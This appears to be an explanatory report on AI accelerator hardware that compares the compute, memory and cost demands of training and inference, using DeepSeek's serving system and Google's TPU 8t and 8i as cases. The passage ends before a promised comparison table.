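# Inference-only hardware and training hardware for AI: how compute is divided between building models and serving them

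## What training and serving each ask of hardware

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models use. The most common are GPUs (graphics processing units), mostly from Nvidia, and TPUs (tensor processing units), designed by Google. AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training computes a model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed. Inference for users, rather than for a company's own experiments, is called serving. Both training and inference handle text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word.

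According to *Frontiers of compute*, by the consultancy McKinsey, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are together committing more than $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, a substantial majority of it for AI infrastructure. Training used to take most of the spending on AI computing, but McKinsey sees the balance shifting towards inference. Companies have mostly bought the same chips for both jobs. Inference-only hardware can produce tokens more cheaply, but its owner cannot switch it to training the next model. Whether the lower cost justifies the lost flexibility depends first on how training and inference each use a chip.

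### A training step

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying the numbers that represent the tokens by a matrix of weights. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides training into a repeated cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimisation step. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers and the model assigns probabilities to each next token. Comparing these with the actual next tokens gives an error. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first and computes a gradient for every weight, which describes how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. In the optimisation step, an algorithm called the optimiser uses the gradients to adjust all the weights slightly before the next batch begins.

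Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, derives these figures from the matrix multiplications. The forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4 operations: 2 to find the gradient for the weight and 2 to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training uses both passes, while inference uses only the forward pass. These figures leave out attention (the part of each layer in which a token draws on earlier tokens), which takes more operations than the rest only in very long texts.

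No single chip can train a large model in a useful time. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model*, works through a hypothetical training run for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. About 18,800 of Google's TPU v5p chips, running at half their peak speed, would need about 17 days. With 16 million tokens in each batch, that is about 940,000 steps of roughly a second and a half each.

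Chips that train a model together must exchange data at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a full copy of the weights and computes gradients on its own slice of the batch. The chips then add their gradients together over the network before updating the weights, which keeps the copies identical. Because every chip needs this sum, one slow or failed chip can hold up all the others. The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not the size of the slice. The exchange can finish while a chip is still computing only if the chip's slice is large enough, which on the TPU v5p means at least 850 tokens per chip even with every network link in use.

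Training also uses memory for data that a finished model doesn't need. The Adam optimiser, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight. With weights at 16 bits and averages at 32 bits, that makes 10 bytes per parameter, so a chip with 96 GB of memory could hold a model of about 9 billion parameters and nothing else. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model estimates that these take up 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model. In practice, engineers discard much of this data and recompute it.

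### An inference request

A user's request goes through two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so they can go through each layer together, much as in the forward pass of training. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer, so its duration determines the delay known as time to first token.

Decode generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, and each step uses every weight again. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes training and prefill as multiplying a matrix by a matrix, and decode for a single user as multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each token still takes 2 operations per parameter, but the chip has to fetch much more data for each operation. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, reports that decode in Alibaba's Qwen3 model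 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

The KV cache connects prefill and decode. In every layer, attention needs two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. To avoid recomputing them at each step, the system stores them during prefill, adds a set with each new token, and rereads the whole cache at every decode step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that a mid-sized model with 64 layers needs an 8 GiB cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens at 8 bits per number. Designers shrink the cache by letting several attention heads, the parallel units of attention, share one set of keys and values. With such sharing, Llama 3.1 70B needs 20 GiB for one user's prompt of about 64,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage vendor MinIO.

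### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

The weights and the KV cache normally sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The processor has to fetch numbers from HBM before it can multiply them. Fetching and multiplying can overlap, so the slower of the two determines how long a computation takes.

Which one is slower depends on a ratio. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves. The chip has a corresponding figure, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, for which ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a supercomputing course, uses the term "machine balance". If the intensity of the work is below the balance of the chip, bandwidth is the limit and some of the arithmetic units stand idle. Engineers call the relation the roofline model, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large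 Language Models* (2026), a review, gives it as a formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives the resulting balance as 298 operations per byte. Each 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 operations per token, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens processed each time the weights are read. In training, each chip processes hundreds or thousands of tokens per read, as it does for any prompt of reasonable length. Decoding for one user processes only one token per read, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

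Serving systems address this by batching. They run the current step of many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. A related technique, speculative decoding, works even for a single user. The system drafts several tokens with little computation, and the large model checks them all in one pass. But batching only shares the reading of the weights. Each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip reads to produce a single token, so the arithmetic intensity of attention stays low however large the batch grows. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that attention during decode is strongly limited by memory bandwidth on essentially every current accelerator.

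### What a token costs

For example, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 100 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 100 GB. The chip in this example has 192 GB of memory, 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and a peak of 4.5 quadrillion (4.5 × 10¹⁵) operations a second, and it rents for $3 an hour. These figures are close to those of Nvidia's B200. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second for a server of eight B200s.

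If the chip serves one user and we ignore the KV cache, reading the 100 GB of weights at 8 terabytes a second takes 12.5 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic for each token, 200 billion operations, takes only 0.04 milliseconds. The user therefore gets 80 tokens a second, and at $3 an hour for the chip, a million tokens cost about $10.

As a chip serves more users at once, the reading time stays at 12.5 milliseconds while the arithmetic grows by 0.04 milliseconds per user, and the two times are equal at a batch of about 280. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the general formula for this batch size as bytes per parameter times arithmetic speed, divided by twice the bandwidth. A smaller batch costs the provider more per token without speeding up answers, while a larger one slows each user's answer without making tokens cheaper. At a batch of 256, just below that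 size, the chip produces about 20,500 tokens a second, still 80 for each user. They cost about $0.04 per million, 1/256 of the cost without batching.

The KV cache removes much of this gain. Suppose each user's cache takes 1 GB. The weights leave 92 GB of memory free, so only 92 users fit. Each step now reads the weights and all 92 caches, 192 GB in total, and takes 24 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic takes only 4. The chip produces about 3,800 tokens a second, or 42 for each user, at a cost of about $0.22 per million tokens, more than five times the figure without the cache.

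The last three rows below change one property of the chip at a time and hold the rent at $3.

| Case | Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, no KV cache | 1 | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | $10.42 |
| Large batch, no KV cache | 256 | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 | $0.04 |
| 1 GB of KV cache per user | 92 | 192 GB | 24 ms | 42 | $0.22 |
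| The same, twice the arithmetic speed | 92 | 192 GB | 24 ms | 42 | $0.22 |
| The same, twice the memory | 284 | 384 GB | 48 ms | 21 | $0.14 |
| The same, twice the bandwidth | 92 | 192 GB | 12 ms | 83 | $0.11 |

The cost of decode depends on the size and bandwidth of the memory. Doubling the size lets more users share each reading of the weights but slows their answers. Doubling the bandwidth halves the cost and doubles everyone's speed, while doubling the arithmetic speed achieves nothing. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues that a watt used for bandwidth also produces more tokens in decode than a watt used for arithmetic.

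Prefill of a million prompt tokens on the same chip takes 44 seconds of arithmetic at peak speed and costs about $0.04, roughly a sixth of the cost of a million output tokens. A training token needs three times as much arithmetic as a prompt token. If the chip does this at 16 bits, which halves its speed, a million training tokens cost $0.22 at peak. A million output tokens cost about as much but need only a third of the operations. MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips and so has an interest in the claim, puts the efficiency of existing models at about 70 per cent in training and about 10 per cent in inference.

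Rents change, so the dollar figures are best read as ratios. A B200 cost $9.52 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the $0.22 would become $0.69. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a lower median posted price of $5.45 for the newest generation, which also includes cheaper chips, compared with $2.12 in October 2024.

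The advertised speeds are also upper limits. *How To Scale Your Model* notes that B200s usually reach only 80 to 85 per cent of their advertised arithmetic speed, which would lower the crossover from 280 users to between 225 and 240. Bandwidth can fall much further below its peak. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decode for a single user on four Nvidia GPUs and found that the slow L4 achieved about 81 per cent of its peak bandwidth but the fast H100 only 27 per cent. Those tests used small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, where reading the weights takes under 5 milliseconds and fixed delays probably account for more of the total time. A 100 GB model should therefore get closer to peak bandwidth.

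The cost depends most on the assumption that each user needs 1 GB of cache. At the rate MinIO gives for Llama 3.1 70B, 1 GB holds about 3,000 tokens, a short conversation. If every user instead had a 64,000-token document, which takes 20 GiB of cache, four users would fit on the chip and a million tokens would cost nearly $5.

### What each job can do without

Much of what a training cluster provides, such as high numerical precision, is of little use in serving. Each training update changes a weight by a tiny fraction that coarse rounding would erase, so training keeps at least some of its numbers at 16 or 32 bits. A finished model can run with much coarser numbers. McKinsey reports that switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can raise inference throughput two- to fourfold, with much of the gain in decode coming from reduced memory traffic. In the example, 4-bit weights would free 50 GB,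 enough for another 50 users, and lower the cost to $0.14.

Serving has no optimiser state either. One chip is enough to serve the example's model, but training it at 10 bytes per parameter would need 1,000 GB of memory, spread over at least six chips, before counting intermediate results.

Serving also does not require synchronising a whole cluster. Each copy of the model answers its own users, and if one copy fails the others carry on. Inference still needs networks, however, because the largest models no longer fit on one chip, and the chips that share a copy exchange data many times per token. Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that these messages are small and frequent, so network latency matters more than bandwidth, whereas designers of training supercomputers focused mostly on bandwidth.

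Low delay is also the main requirement that serving has and training does not. Users expect a response within seconds, whereas a training run lasts weeks and it doesn't matter whether a given step takes one second or two. A provider can speed up decode by splitting the weights over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips must then combine their partial results after each multiplication, about four times per layer, and beyond a certain number of chips these exchanges take more time than the split saves. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with short texts and plenty of demand, the fastest achievable speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Jobs that can run overnight, such as sorting a large archive, avoid this trade-off.

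Demand from users also rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock. A provider that wants to answer promptly at the busiest hour must own enough chips for that hour, and those chips have less to do the rest of the day. When fewer people are using a chip, it also runs smaller batches, which raises the cost per token. If the 92 users in the example drop to 23 at night, each gets faster answers, but a million tokens cost $0.56 instead of $0.22. Companies can use the spare capacity for work that is not urgent.

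A training cluster can be built wherever there is land and electricity. Serving benefits from being near users, but for a chatbot the delay from distance is hardly noticeable. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and because the answer arrives as a stream, the user waits for that trip once, not for every token. The delay matters for live speech and for software agents that send hundreds of short requests in sequence.

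Training and serving overlap somewhat. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, involves a great deal of inference because the model generates large numbers of answers.

### Three meanings of dedicated inference hardware

A company that announces hardware "for inference" may mean a chip, a system or a share of its capacity. The savings and the loss of flexibility differ greatly among the three.

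A chip designed for inference has a fixed balance of arithmetic, memory and network to suit that job. It may lack the precision or memory that training needs, and software can't add them later. Groq and Cerebras, which make chips with unusually large amounts of on-chip memory, work in this direction. The idea is new among GPUs and TPUs. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that none was designed solely for language-model inference, and that inference versions had been scaled-down training systems. Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's Jalapeño have since changed that. McKinsey estimates that custom inference chips could cut the cost per token by 70 to 80 per cent on the work they suit, but its examples include TPUs in general and Amazon's Trainium. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Trainium is also a training chip, so the estimate is little help in judging what a company gains by giving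 up training altogether.

Engineers can also set up a system of general-purpose chips for inference. Nvidia's GPUs both train and serve models, and engineers tailor a system to serving through its software, number format, batch sizes and network. Some providers, for example, run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. The gains can be very large, as batching alone produced the fall from $10 to $0.04 in the example. The owner can still return the chips to training, although a network designed for serving may make them poor at it.

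Reserving capacity does not require special engineering. A company decides that certain chips will serve users and others will train models and run experiments, and it can change that decision within days or even hours unless customer contracts prevent it. The reservation determines how many tokens users can have and how much computing is left for the next model, but it does not make tokens cheaper.

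## How DeepSeek gets cheap tokens from general-purpose chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and serves its models on the same type of GPU, the Nvidia H800. Nvidia made this version of the H100, which has slower links between chips, for export to China. In March 2025 DeepSeek published *Day 6*, an overview of the system that serves V3, its general chat model, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It includes figures for a full day of operation. Since DeepSeek used the same type of chip for training, the low cost of its tokens must come from the design of the model and the way engineers set up the machines.

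V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. Another expert, which is shared, processes every token. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. A token therefore needs little arithmetic for a model of this size, but the system still has to store every expert. At 8 bits per number, the weights take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a node, which is a server with eight H800s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, the model's designers fitted each decision to the limits of the hardware.

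### Separate machines for prefill and decode

A decode step takes a few hundredths of a second, while prefill of a long prompt can take seconds. If the same chips do both, each new prompt delays the answers to requests already in the batch. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes this problem in tests of V4 Pro, a later DeepSeek model, with the open-source serving program SGLang. SGLang kept prioritising prefill, so its developers forced it to run decode steps in between. Output rose by 141 per cent, but the median wait for the first token increased from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

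DeepSeek avoids this trade-off by running prefill and decode on separate machines. A prompt first goes to a prefill unit of 4 nodes (32 GPUs), which computes the KV cache and the first token. The cache then moves over the network to a decode unit of 18 nodes (144 GPUs), which generates the rest of the answer. Engineers can choose the batch size and how the model is split across GPUs separately for each unit.

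The drawback of separation is having to transfer the cache, but V3's cache is unusually small. Standard attention with V3's 128 heads would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 for the token's position, that all the heads share. At 16 bits per number, the cache for a 5,000-token conversation takes about 350 MB across the model's 61 layers, compared with 20 GB for standard attention.

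The compression also makes memory bandwidth less of a limit on attention, because the chip reads one short list and uses it for all 128 heads, performing many more operations per byte. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that this arithmetic intensity is more than a hundred times that of standard attention, which brings decode much closer to a modern GPU's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth.

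Separating prefill from decode does not always help. When AMD's engineers ran V4 Pro on 16 of the company's MI355X chips, eight for prefill and eight for decode, Quilici and colleagues saw only slight gains at high throughput, and worse results where users wanted fast answers. They attributed this largely to AMD's software, which was less mature than Nvidia's for this kind of setup.

### Experts spread over many chips

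Batching works less well in a mixture-of-experts model, because the users in a batch need different experts. With 8 of 256 experts active, each expert receives on average 1/32 of the tokens. An H100-class chip needs about 300 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the batch must contain about 9,600 users for every expert to receive enough. Their caches alone would fill more than 3 terabytes, several times the memory of a node.

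DeepSeek uses expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs. In a decode unit, each of the 144 GPUs holds two of the selectable experts from every mixture-of-experts layer, plus a copy of the shared expert. Each GPU also stores the caches and computes the attention for its own group of users. It then sends each token to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts and collects the results. Each expert therefore receives tokens from the users of all 144 GPUs. Each GPU reads only about 8 GB of the model's roughly 656 GB of expert weights per step, which also makes answers faster.

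DeepSeek's service ran very large batches. A decode node produced about 14,800 tokens a second and each user received 20 to 22, so a node served about 700 people at once and a decode unit about 12,700. Each expert therefore received about 400 tokens per step, which the system processed in two halves of about 200. The technical report describes an earlier arrangement, with 320 GPUs per decode unit and one expert on each GPU. In that arrangement, an expert's batch was usually no more than 256 tokens, and memory access was still the bottleneck.

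An operator with few users cannot fill such batches. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by a German AI company, concludes that a provider needs several nodes to host this kind of model effectively. A hospital running V3 privately for a hundred doctors would pay far more per token than DeepSeek does, even on identical chips.

The SGLang team has reproduced DeepSeek's method on 12 nodes of H100s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per node. The output figure is higher than DeepSeek's, but the test used chips with faster links and prompts of 2,000 tokens, which are shorter than the conversations in DeepSeek's service. *Deploying DeepSeek with SGLang*, a summary of the team's work, compares the method with tensor parallelism, a simpler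 set-up that splits every weight matrix across the chips. With the same model and chips, the method produced up to five times as much output, so the whole gain came from the set-up.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper on a competing model, criticises expert parallelism on two grounds. Long conversations add work for attention but not for the experts, so the expert weights are underused while the GPU processes the caches. Every GPU also does both jobs, so all the GPUs must be the same type. The paper proposes separate groups of chips for attention and for experts. However, a uniform fleet is an advantage for a company that wants to move its chips between serving and training.

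### Hiding communication and balancing the load

Expert parallelism requires a lot of communication. In each of the 58 layers with experts, every token has to travel to its experts and back, and a GPU that waited for the results would waste much of its time. DeepSeek therefore splits each batch into two halves, so that the GPUs can compute on one half while the network carries the data of the other. In prefill, the two halves alternate. In decode, attention takes longer than the other stages, so DeepSeek divides it into two steps and runs the work as a five-stage pipeline.

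The H800 has no separate processor for this traffic, so V3's engineers reserved 20 of the chip's 132 processing cores for moving data, about 15 per cent of its computing capacity. They call this inefficient and ask chip makers for hardware to do the job instead. They used this method in training and prefill, but for decode they chose direct transfers between GPUs, which have less delay.

Each layer also finishes only when its slowest GPU does, so uneven loads slow inference. One load balancer spreads prompts so that the prefill GPUs have similar numbers of tokens to process. Another evens out the number of requests and the amount of KV cache on the decode GPUs. A third handles experts that receive more tokens than others. The system makes 32 extra copies of the busiest ones, and the technical report suggests updating the selection about every ten minutes based on live traffic.

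### Reusing prompts

Many requests begin with text that the system has already processed. An application may put the same instructions before every question, and a chat program resends the whole conversation with each new message. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests with the same beginning have the same cache up to the point where they differ. DeepSeek keeps these caches on disk and loads them when a prompt with the same beginning arrives.

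On the day DeepSeek describes, 56 per cent of input tokens came from this cache. Without it, the prefill machines would have had to process 2.3 times as many tokens. DeepSeek passes part of the saving on to customers. At the time, it charged $0.14 per million R1 input tokens found in the cache and $0.55 per million for the rest.

### A day of operation

The figures cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, for V3 and R1 together.

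| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Nodes in use, on average | 226.75 (1,814 GPUs) |
| Nodes in use, at peak | 278 (2,224 GPUs) |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion from the cache |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Input per node during prefill | about 73,700 tokens a second, cached tokens included |
| Output per node during decode | about 14,800 tokens a second |
| Average text held in the cache per output token | 4,989 tokens |
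| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 |

At the stated speeds, the input would occupy about 95 nodes around the clock and the output about 131, which add up to the reported average. By this split, output cost about $0.30 per million tokens, and prompt tokens that the system had to compute cost about $0.14 per million.

Training V3 on the same type of chip took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, according to its technical report, which works out to $0.36 per million tokens. An output token cost nearly as much as a training token, although training does three times as much arithmetic with the weights per token. The same was true of the simplified chip in the earlier example. Even with 12,700 users in a batch, a GPU does much less arithmetic per hour during decode than during training.

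The theoretical revenue is what DeepSeek would have earned by charging R1's prices for every token. It exceeds the cost by 545 per cent. Headlines such as The Edge Malaysia's *China's DeepSeek says theoretical profit margin is 545% for its AI models* (2025) called this a profit margin, but margins are normally calculated as a share of revenue, which gives about 85 per cent.

DeepSeek wrote that its real revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical sum because V3 was much cheaper than R1, people used the website and the app for free, and customers paid less at night. The company did not publish its real revenue. About 15 per cent of the theoretical sum would have covered the $87,072 cost, but that cost includes only GPU rent at an assumed price, not salaries, research or model training.

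### Serving compared with training

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the model's training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final stages of training took 5,000.

Serving used about 43,500 GPU-hours a day, so at that rate it would match the whole training run in 64 days. The service occupied almost as many GPUs on average as the training cluster had. Because serving continues for as long as people use the model, a saving of a few per cent in serving soon outweighs the same percentage saving in training.

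The comparison makes training look smaller than it was. The 2.788 million hours cover only the official run. DeepSeek states that they leave out earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. V3 also learned part of its reasoning from a model of the R1 series, and the published breakdown has no entry for training that model. The serving figure includes R1's users as well as V3's. It also comes from a single day, about a month after the release of R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and demand on other days may have been quite different.

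### Research at night

DeepSeek's users are much less active at night. The company uses all its nodes to serve them during the busiest hours of the day, then moves some nodes to research and training as demand falls.

If DeepSeek had reserved 278 nodes for serving at all hours, about 51 of them would have been idle on average. The idle time would come to 9,840 GPU-hours a day, worth $19,680 at $2 an hour. Over about 283 days, those idle hours would equal the GPU-hours used in V3's official training run.

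With DeepSeek's pattern of demand, inference-only machines would have to cost about 18 per cent less per hour than GPUs of the same speed to make up for their idle time. That discount is a rough measure of what the GPUs' flexibility is worth, and it is modest compared with the savings that makers of inference chips advertise.

The value of the night hours could be lower than $2. A large training run needs the same chips for weeks, so machines that return to serving every morning are better suited to short experiments. Inference-only machines could also do less urgent work at night, such as generating training data, and a company with customers in many time zones would see smaller swings in demand. The figure could also be higher, because a company short of chips may value an extra hour of research at more than the rent.

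Moving nodes between training and serving is practical because DeepSeek's serving setup keeps what training needs. The serving nodes are still connected to the fast network that links all the GPUs in the cluster. Serving uses the same 8-bit numbers as training for most multiplications, although coarser numbers would have made it cheaper. DeepSeek's libraries for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts support both jobs.

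### What DeepSeek's models cost to run in 2026

InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, shows how much these costs have changed since then. Its engineers run open models on more than a thousand chips, mostly Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and repeat the tests as the software improves. For each system, they vary the number of simultaneous users and record the total throughput and the speed each user sees. The results form a curve of cost against speed.

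SemiAnalysis calculates the cost per token by dividing a chip's hourly cost by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. The hourly cost is an estimate of what a very large cloud company pays to own and run the chip, such as $1.73 for a B200 or $2.31 for each GPU in a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with fast links between them. Customers who rent the chips pay several times as much.

The benchmark's older tests use prompts of fixed length, typically 8,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which imitates coding agents. Quilici and colleagues recorded their company's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and selected 393 sessions. They replaced the text with synthetic tokens to protect privacy, but preserved the length and timing of the requests and the pattern of repeated text.

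A test begins with every session partly complete, so that the caches are full, as they would be in a running service. The system then receives requests for an hour, with pauses where the agent would run its tools. According to vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, the median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 input tokens but only 444 output tokens. More than 96 per cent of the input can come from the cache.

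AgentX therefore tests memory as much as arithmetic. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory than the B200, and the weights take up a fixed amount of it. Quilici and colleagues found that this left room for 43 million tokens of KV cache on a server of eight B300s, about twice the 22 million on a server of eight B200s. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server's fast memory already held 91 per cent of the input. With about half as many sessions, the B200 server's fast memory held 73 per cent, and nearly 20 per cent had to be fetched from the host computer's slower memory.

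DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The table gives its cost on AgentX in dollars per million tokens, from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* and an earlier edition of the same comparison. The exact speeds were 72, 109 and 147 tokens a second in the earlier edition and 70, 111 and 151 in the later one.

| System | About 70 tokens a second per user | About 110 | About 150 |
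|---|---|---|---|
| B200, earlier | $0.059 | $0.082 | $0.158 |
| GB300 NVL72, earlier | $0.008 | $0.098 | $0.177 |
| B300, later | $0.037 | $0.073 | $0.121 |
| GB300 NVL72, later | $0.009 | $0.028 | $0.179 |

The rack is much cheaper at 70 tokens a second but more expensive at 150, mostly because of expert parallelism. At the lower speed, the later GB300 test ran about 530 sessions at once, which provided enough work for experts on many chips. At the higher speed, it ran about one session and the B300 ran about two, so the rack's extra links were barely used.

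The rack's lead at low speeds is probably smaller than it looks. Its best results come from using separate machines for prefill and decode, and for such systems InferenceX divides the cost by the chips of one phase rather than by all the chips. SemiAnalysis warns against comparing these results directly with those of systems that run both phases on the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* shows much smaller differences at 50 tokens a second. The B200 is cheapest at slightly under $0.008, followed by the B300 and GB300 at $0.011 each and AMD's MI355X at $0.018.

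These prices count every token, including cached input, which costs very little. By the same measure, DeepSeek's day in 2025 cost $0.11 per million tokens, but 22 per cent of its tokens were output, compared with well under 1 per cent in AgentX. The older test, where one token in nine is output and nothing comes from the cache, is a fairer comparison. In that test, SemiAnalysis estimated that V4 Pro cost about $0.06 per million tokens on both the GB200 and GB300 racks, at 64 tokens a second. That is roughly half the 2025 cost for a larger model running three times as fast, though the test used 4-bit numbers, newer chips and a smaller share of output.

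Software accounts for much of the change within 2026. On the same GB300 chips, the cost at about 110 tokens a second fell from $0.098 to $0.028 between the two editions in the table, and SemiAnalysis' newer *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives $0.008 at 103 tokens a second and $0.029 at 168. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in the model's performance within 26 days, although a gain that large suggests the first version ran badly. A cost advantage measured on one date may therefore reflect the state of the software more than the design of the chip.

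Very fast answers remain expensive on GPUs. In the test with fixed prompts, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists the cost of serving V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user as $1.41 per million tokens on the B300, $2.10 on the GB300 and $5.92 on the GB200. The GB200's cost at that speed is about a hundred times its cost at 64 tokens a second.

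## Google's separate chips for training and inference, TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Unlike DeepSeek, which had to fit its model and software to another company's GPU, Google designs its own accelerators and can change the chip too. In April 2026 it announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Because both belong to the same generation, their differences show what Google's engineers think each job needs.

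Google's first TPU, from 2015, only did inference. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Google's conference talk, describes it as a card that plugged into a server. The second version followed in 2017 and could also train models. Google then roughly alternated between designs that favoured training and designs that favoured inference. In 2023 it released two versions, the cheaper v5e and the faster v5p, but they differed mainly in price and scale. Up to 256 v5e chips could work as one group, compared with 8,960 v5p chips. The seventh generation, Ironwood, reached customers in late 2025. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* describes it as a design for both training and inference.

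In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, says Google based the split on a forecast. Hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google had to predict customers' needs years ahead. It expected demand for inference to rise as companies put large models into use. The growth of AI agents, which work through many steps by themselves, then convinced Google that separate chips were worthwhile. The technology site i-SCOOP dates the decision to 2024.

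At the conference, Google's speakers also argued against a single chip that compromises between training and inference. Circuits that a job doesn't use, known as dark silicon, still take up area and part of the power budget. That matters more when electricity is scarce, and Vahdat writes that power and chip supply now both limit data centres.

### The two designs compared

Most figures below come from Google's technical description, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The rest come from the conference talk and press reports. A hop is one link a message crosses on its way between chips.

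| Property | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Pretraining | Serving, reasoning and later stages of training |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 12.6 quadrillion operations a second | 10.1 quadrillion |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | about 6.3 quadrillion (derived) | about 10.1 quadrillion (uncertain) |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 terabytes a second | 8.6 terabytes a second |
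| SRAM (memory on the chip) | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Bandwidth between chips | 19.2 terabits a second | 19.2 terabits a second |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Longest path among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops |
| Largest group | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips, of which 1,024 active |
| Special unit | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
| Host processor | Google's Axion | Google's Axion, one for every two TPUs |

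The chips' 8-bit speeds are uncertain. Google says that 4-bit numbers double the 8t's speed, which implies 6.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. For the 8i, heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations a second for a group of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 quadrillion per chip. Google's table lists that same figure as the 4-bit speed. Either the 8i runs both formats equally fast or one of the labels is wrong.

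The 8t has more 4-bit arithmetic and the 8i has more memory bandwidth. With 4-bit weights, the 8t needs to process about 480 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the 8i needs only about 290. Training easily supplies that many tokens, but decode often doesn't.

The 100 GB model from the earlier example shows the effect, again with 1 GB of KV cache per user. The table also includes Ironwood, whose memory figures follow from a comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*.

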